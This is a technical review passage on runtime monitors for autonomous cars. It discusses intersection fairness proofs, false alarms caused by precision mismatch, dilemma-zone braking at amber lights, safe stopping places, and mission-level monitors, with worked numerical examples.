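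A fair rule prevents starvation by ensuring that any car that keeps waiting for the junction eventually gets it. At all-way stops, Bozga and Sifakis let the car that has waited longest go first, so the eastbound car would wait for at most one northbound car, because the next one would reach the line later. But their rule for merging roads uses fixed priorities, so a steady stream on the main road could still starve a side-road car if the timing always favoured the main road.

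*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024) proves more generally that every car eventually gets through if its protocol starts from a fair policy that never admits two conflicting cars. The protocol then lets further cars go, in a rotating order of priority, if they know they will not conflict with the others.

A proof that every car arrives must rule out deadlock as well as establish fairness, because fairness alone cannot clear a full roundabout. Cai and colleagues give such a proof for a grid of streets with traffic lights, where all cars follow the same protocol and communicate without errors. Each car counts the steps since it last made progress. When a lane change would conflict with another car's plan, the car with the higher count goes first.

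Their proof holds only in sparse traffic. If the smallest loop in the network has M grid points, not counting those in junctions, the whole network must contain fewer than M − 1 cars, because in the worst case every car could end up on that loop. One small block therefore limits the number of cars in an entire city. Bozga and Sifakis count the cars on each loop separately, which allows far more traffic, but they prove only that at least one car moves.

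Cai and colleagues also simulated more cars than their theorem covers, with 100 runs on each of three maps, and found no collisions or deadlocks. After 250 steps, an average of 77%, 36% and 43% of the cars had arrived on the three maps. This is compatible with the theorem, because new cars kept entering during the runs and the theorem guarantees only that cars eventually arrive. That guarantee is of little use to a passenger because it sets no deadline.

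### Safe plans that the monitor rejects

A monitor can also delay a car on a clear road by rejecting a safe plan. This is a false alarm, which many papers call a false positive.

In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević trace many false alarms to differences in precision between the monitor and the planner. In their design, the monitor has its own perception software, which is simpler than the planner's and therefore easier to trust. It also locates objects less precisely, so it has to treat more of the road around them as occupied. Suppose a car 2 metres wide has to pass through a 3-metre gap between two parked vans. If the planner allows for an error of 20 centimetres on each side, 2.6 metres remain and the car fits. If the monitor allows for 60 centimetres, only 1.8 metres remain, so it rejects the plan although nothing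 is faulty.

Mehmed and colleagues warn that needless braking can cause a crash, because the driver behind may not expect it. Suppose a car follows 10 metres behind the ego vehicle, both at 20 m/s, and its driver takes a second to respond. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower then brakes equally hard, the follower hits it 1.75 seconds after the ego vehicle began braking, travelling 8 m/s faster. Under RSS the follower is responsible, since it was much too close, but the crash would not have happened without the false alarm.

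Their remedy is to send the monitor's map of free space to the planner, which then plans only within the area that both maps show as free. In the example, the planner would look for another route instead of proposing the gap. Sharing the map cannot make the planner less safe, because a faulty map from the monitor can only remove road from the planner's options. The monitor still checks the resulting plan.

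Mehmed and colleagues proved by k-induction that the check raises no false alarms, meaning that as long as the planner's side works correctly, it rejects a trajectory only if the monitor is faulty. This form of induction assumes that a property holds for k steps in a row and shows that it holds in the next. An expert built the model and proof in less than a month.

However, the model contains no road geometry. It assumes that when both sides work correctly, the planner can always find a trajectory in the shared area. If the gap between the vans is the only way through, the shared area contains no trajectory, and the car waits in front of a gap it could have used. The method replaces sudden braking with earlier caution, but the car still loses some progress because the monitor's representation of the scene is coarse.

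### The dilemma zone at traffic lights

When a light turns amber, a car may be too close to stop and too far away to clear the junction in time. Let v be its speed, b its braking deceleration, T the duration of the amber phase, and L the combined length of the junction and the car. Ignoring response time, the car can stop if it is at least X_C = v²/(2b) from the line. It can clear the junction at constant speed if it is no more than X₀ = vT − L from the line. If X₀ is smaller than X_C, the stretch between them is the dilemma zone.

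At 50 km/h, with b = 3.4 m/s², a three-second amber phase, a 20-metre junction and a 4.5-metre car, the zone runs from 17 to 28 metres before the line. It disappears if

T ≥ v/2b + L/v,

which here means an amber phase of 3.8 seconds. Approaching more slowly would not help in this case, because a slower car also takes longer to clear the junction.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built a monitor for this situation. If the light turns amber while the car is within X₀ of the line, the monitor lets it continue. If the car is in the dilemma zone, the monitor orders emergency braking. If the car is further back, it brakes gently once it is X_C from the line.

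Emergency braking works if the brakes can deliver much more than the deceleration b used to calculate X_C. At 8 m/s², the car in the example needs only 12 metres to stop. But if the road is too slippery to brake at more than 2 m/s², a car 30 metres from the line would stop 18 metres beyond it, inside the junction. If it kept going, it would clear the junction about a second after the light turned red. The monitor is also stricter than the Vienna Convention, the international road traffic treaty from which Aniculaesei and Elhajji derived its rules. The Convention lets a driver pass an amber light if stopping safely is impossible.

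Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor in the AirSim simulator, in 100 runs at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h. The car committed no violations, and the monitor reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds, well below the 100 milliseconds they take as the limit for safe driving. At 50 km/h the car travels only 0.9 metres in 65 milliseconds, so the monitor's speed matters much less than its choice of action. In the test scenarios the car approached red lights on straight roads, and they give no separate results for cars caught in the dilemma zone, so the runs are weak evidence that the monitor handles the dilemma well.

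A second test placed the car at 27 distances from a light, with other lights nearby. The monitor found every relevant light within 76 metres and measured its distance to within 0.4 metres. When the car was closer than 25 metres, the monitor also wrongly treated one to four lights for other lanes or directions as relevant. If one of these turned amber, it could trigger needless emergency braking just before the junction.

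### Places where a car should not stop

Most of the proofs treat a stationary car as safe, but its safety depends on where it stops. Suppose the ego vehicle stops in a tunnel, and a bend hides it from drivers until they are 80 metres away. A driver at 30 m/s who responds in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop, so would hit the ego vehicle at about 17 m/s. On a straight motorway drivers can see further, but a lorry may hide the stationary car until the lorry changes lanes. A contract that only forbids the ego vehicle to drive into others would allow both stops.

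A car that stops in a junction can block traffic in every direction. The Runtime could prevent this by never letting a reserved space end inside a junction, so that a car enters only when there is room for it on the far side. The Vienna Convention similarly bars drivers from proceeding on green unless they can clear the junction before the lights change.

Stationary driverless cars already hold up other traffic. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that two Waymo cars held up a driver at a junction for 50 minutes in June 2026. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes cars that ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. Neither report suggests that a monitor was at fault.

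A better final state would be a hard shoulder, a lay-by or the road beyond the tunnel. Aniculaesei and Elhajji suggest a "limp-home mode", in which a damaged car slowly pulls over. The only change to the induction over verified trajectories is that each one must end in an approved place. The monitor would then have to check much longer trajectories. At 20 m/s, a car 500 metres from the end of a tunnel needs 25 seconds to leave it, but only 3.3 seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². Predictions of other traffic become very uncertain over 25 seconds, and the car needs working sensors throughout. A practical design would therefore also retain in-lane braking as a last resort.

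### Safe commands that ruin the journey

Even if every motion is safe and the car never gets stuck, it may not reach its destination. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) distinguish platform-level monitors from mission-level monitors. Platform-level monitors check things like distances to other cars and the road edge, while mission-level monitors also check whether the car can still complete its journey.

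They extended the simulator highway-env with checkpoints the car must visit, zones it may not enter and a limited budget for the trip. They inserted faults into the planner's high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, crossing a forbidden zone or wasting so much of the budget that the car could no longer finish. Their monitor predicts the next few steps under each command. If it predicts a breach of the safety limits or the mission's requirements, it substitutes a fallback command that keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

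They compared six configurations in 108 runs each.

| Configuration | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs entering a forbidden zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission monitor, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Platform monitor with prediction | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 41% |
| Simplex, platform level | 44% | 0% | 31% |
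| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The platform-level monitors scored zero because they were designed without information about checkpoints, zones or budgets. Of the two mission monitors, the one that checked only the present state detected 41% of the faults but completed no more missions, because it usually intervened too late. A monitor that checks for a collision instead of room to stop has the same weakness. The mission monitor that looked ahead raised completion to only 52% with a one-step horizon and to 72% with four steps, and longer horizons added almost nothing.

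Tsai and Hariri also replaced the rule-based planner with a trained neural network and ran each configuration 36 times. The network completed 28% of missions on its own, 25% with a platform-level Simplex monitor and 75% with the mission monitor.

The improvement is large, but the monitor was built to find exactly the kinds of faults that were inserted, so it may do less well against others. It also lacks a proof that the fallback can rescue the mission. Tsai and Hariri found that in 30 failed runs, the fallback had started every time but was not enough. In 24 of the 30, the car also broke a platform-level safety limit.

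An inductive version would need an invariant for the journey, such as that an electric car always has enough charge to reach a charger. With 40 kilometres of range and a charger 30 kilometres away, the monitor could allow an 8-kilometre detour but not a 15-kilometre one. Traffic jams complicate this, because a waiting car also uses energy.

### Caution or permissiveness

The case for a cautious monitor is that a needless stop usually wastes some time, while a missed hazard can kill someone. In the highway simulations of Prebet and colleagues, both monitors prevented every crash and caused little or no loss of reward for the network in normal traffic. Too little caution can also hurt a company more than delays do. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that after California's ban, Waymo suspended freeway driving throughout the country.

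The argument for a more permissive monitor is that needless interventions can also hurt people, for example when a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind runs into it. Aniculaesei and Elhajji cite research in which overcautious automated cars caused delays at junctions that made rear-end and sideswipe collisions more likely. False alarms are also common enough to matter. In Pek and Althoff's recorded drive near Munich, just over half of the monitor's interventions were unjustified. Tsai and Hariri's monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far it looked ahead. These percentages are very rough, because Tsai and Hariri's success rates without faults are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting.

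Designers should first remove precautions that add no safety. When the monitor rejected an action in the highway simulations, braking at once prevented no more crashes than letting the network take its next-best permitted action. Right-of-way rules would have removed most of the false alarms near Munich. Sharing the monitor's map with the planner also avoids sudden braking without weakening the monitor's check.

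A trade-off remains when the sensors leave it unclear whether a plan is safe. *Increasing Resilience of Automated Vehicles Against Misperception* (2024) treats this as an optimisation problem. The condition for starting a manoeuvre should permit unsafe manoeuvres no more often than society accepts and, within that limit, permit safe ones as often as possible. These priorities are sensible, but they leave out the crashes that needless braking causes. If, per million kilometres, a stricter setting prevents one collision and adds 100 needless emergency stops, it is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 100 of those stops causes an equally serious crash. None of these studies measured that fraction.

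The fraction also depends on how hard the monitor brakes. If the ego vehicle in the earlier example had braked at 2 m/s² instead of 8, the driver 10 metres behind could have responded in time, and the gap would have shrunk by less than 1.5 metres. The monitor would have to intervene earlier, and so more often, to brake that gently for real hazards as well.
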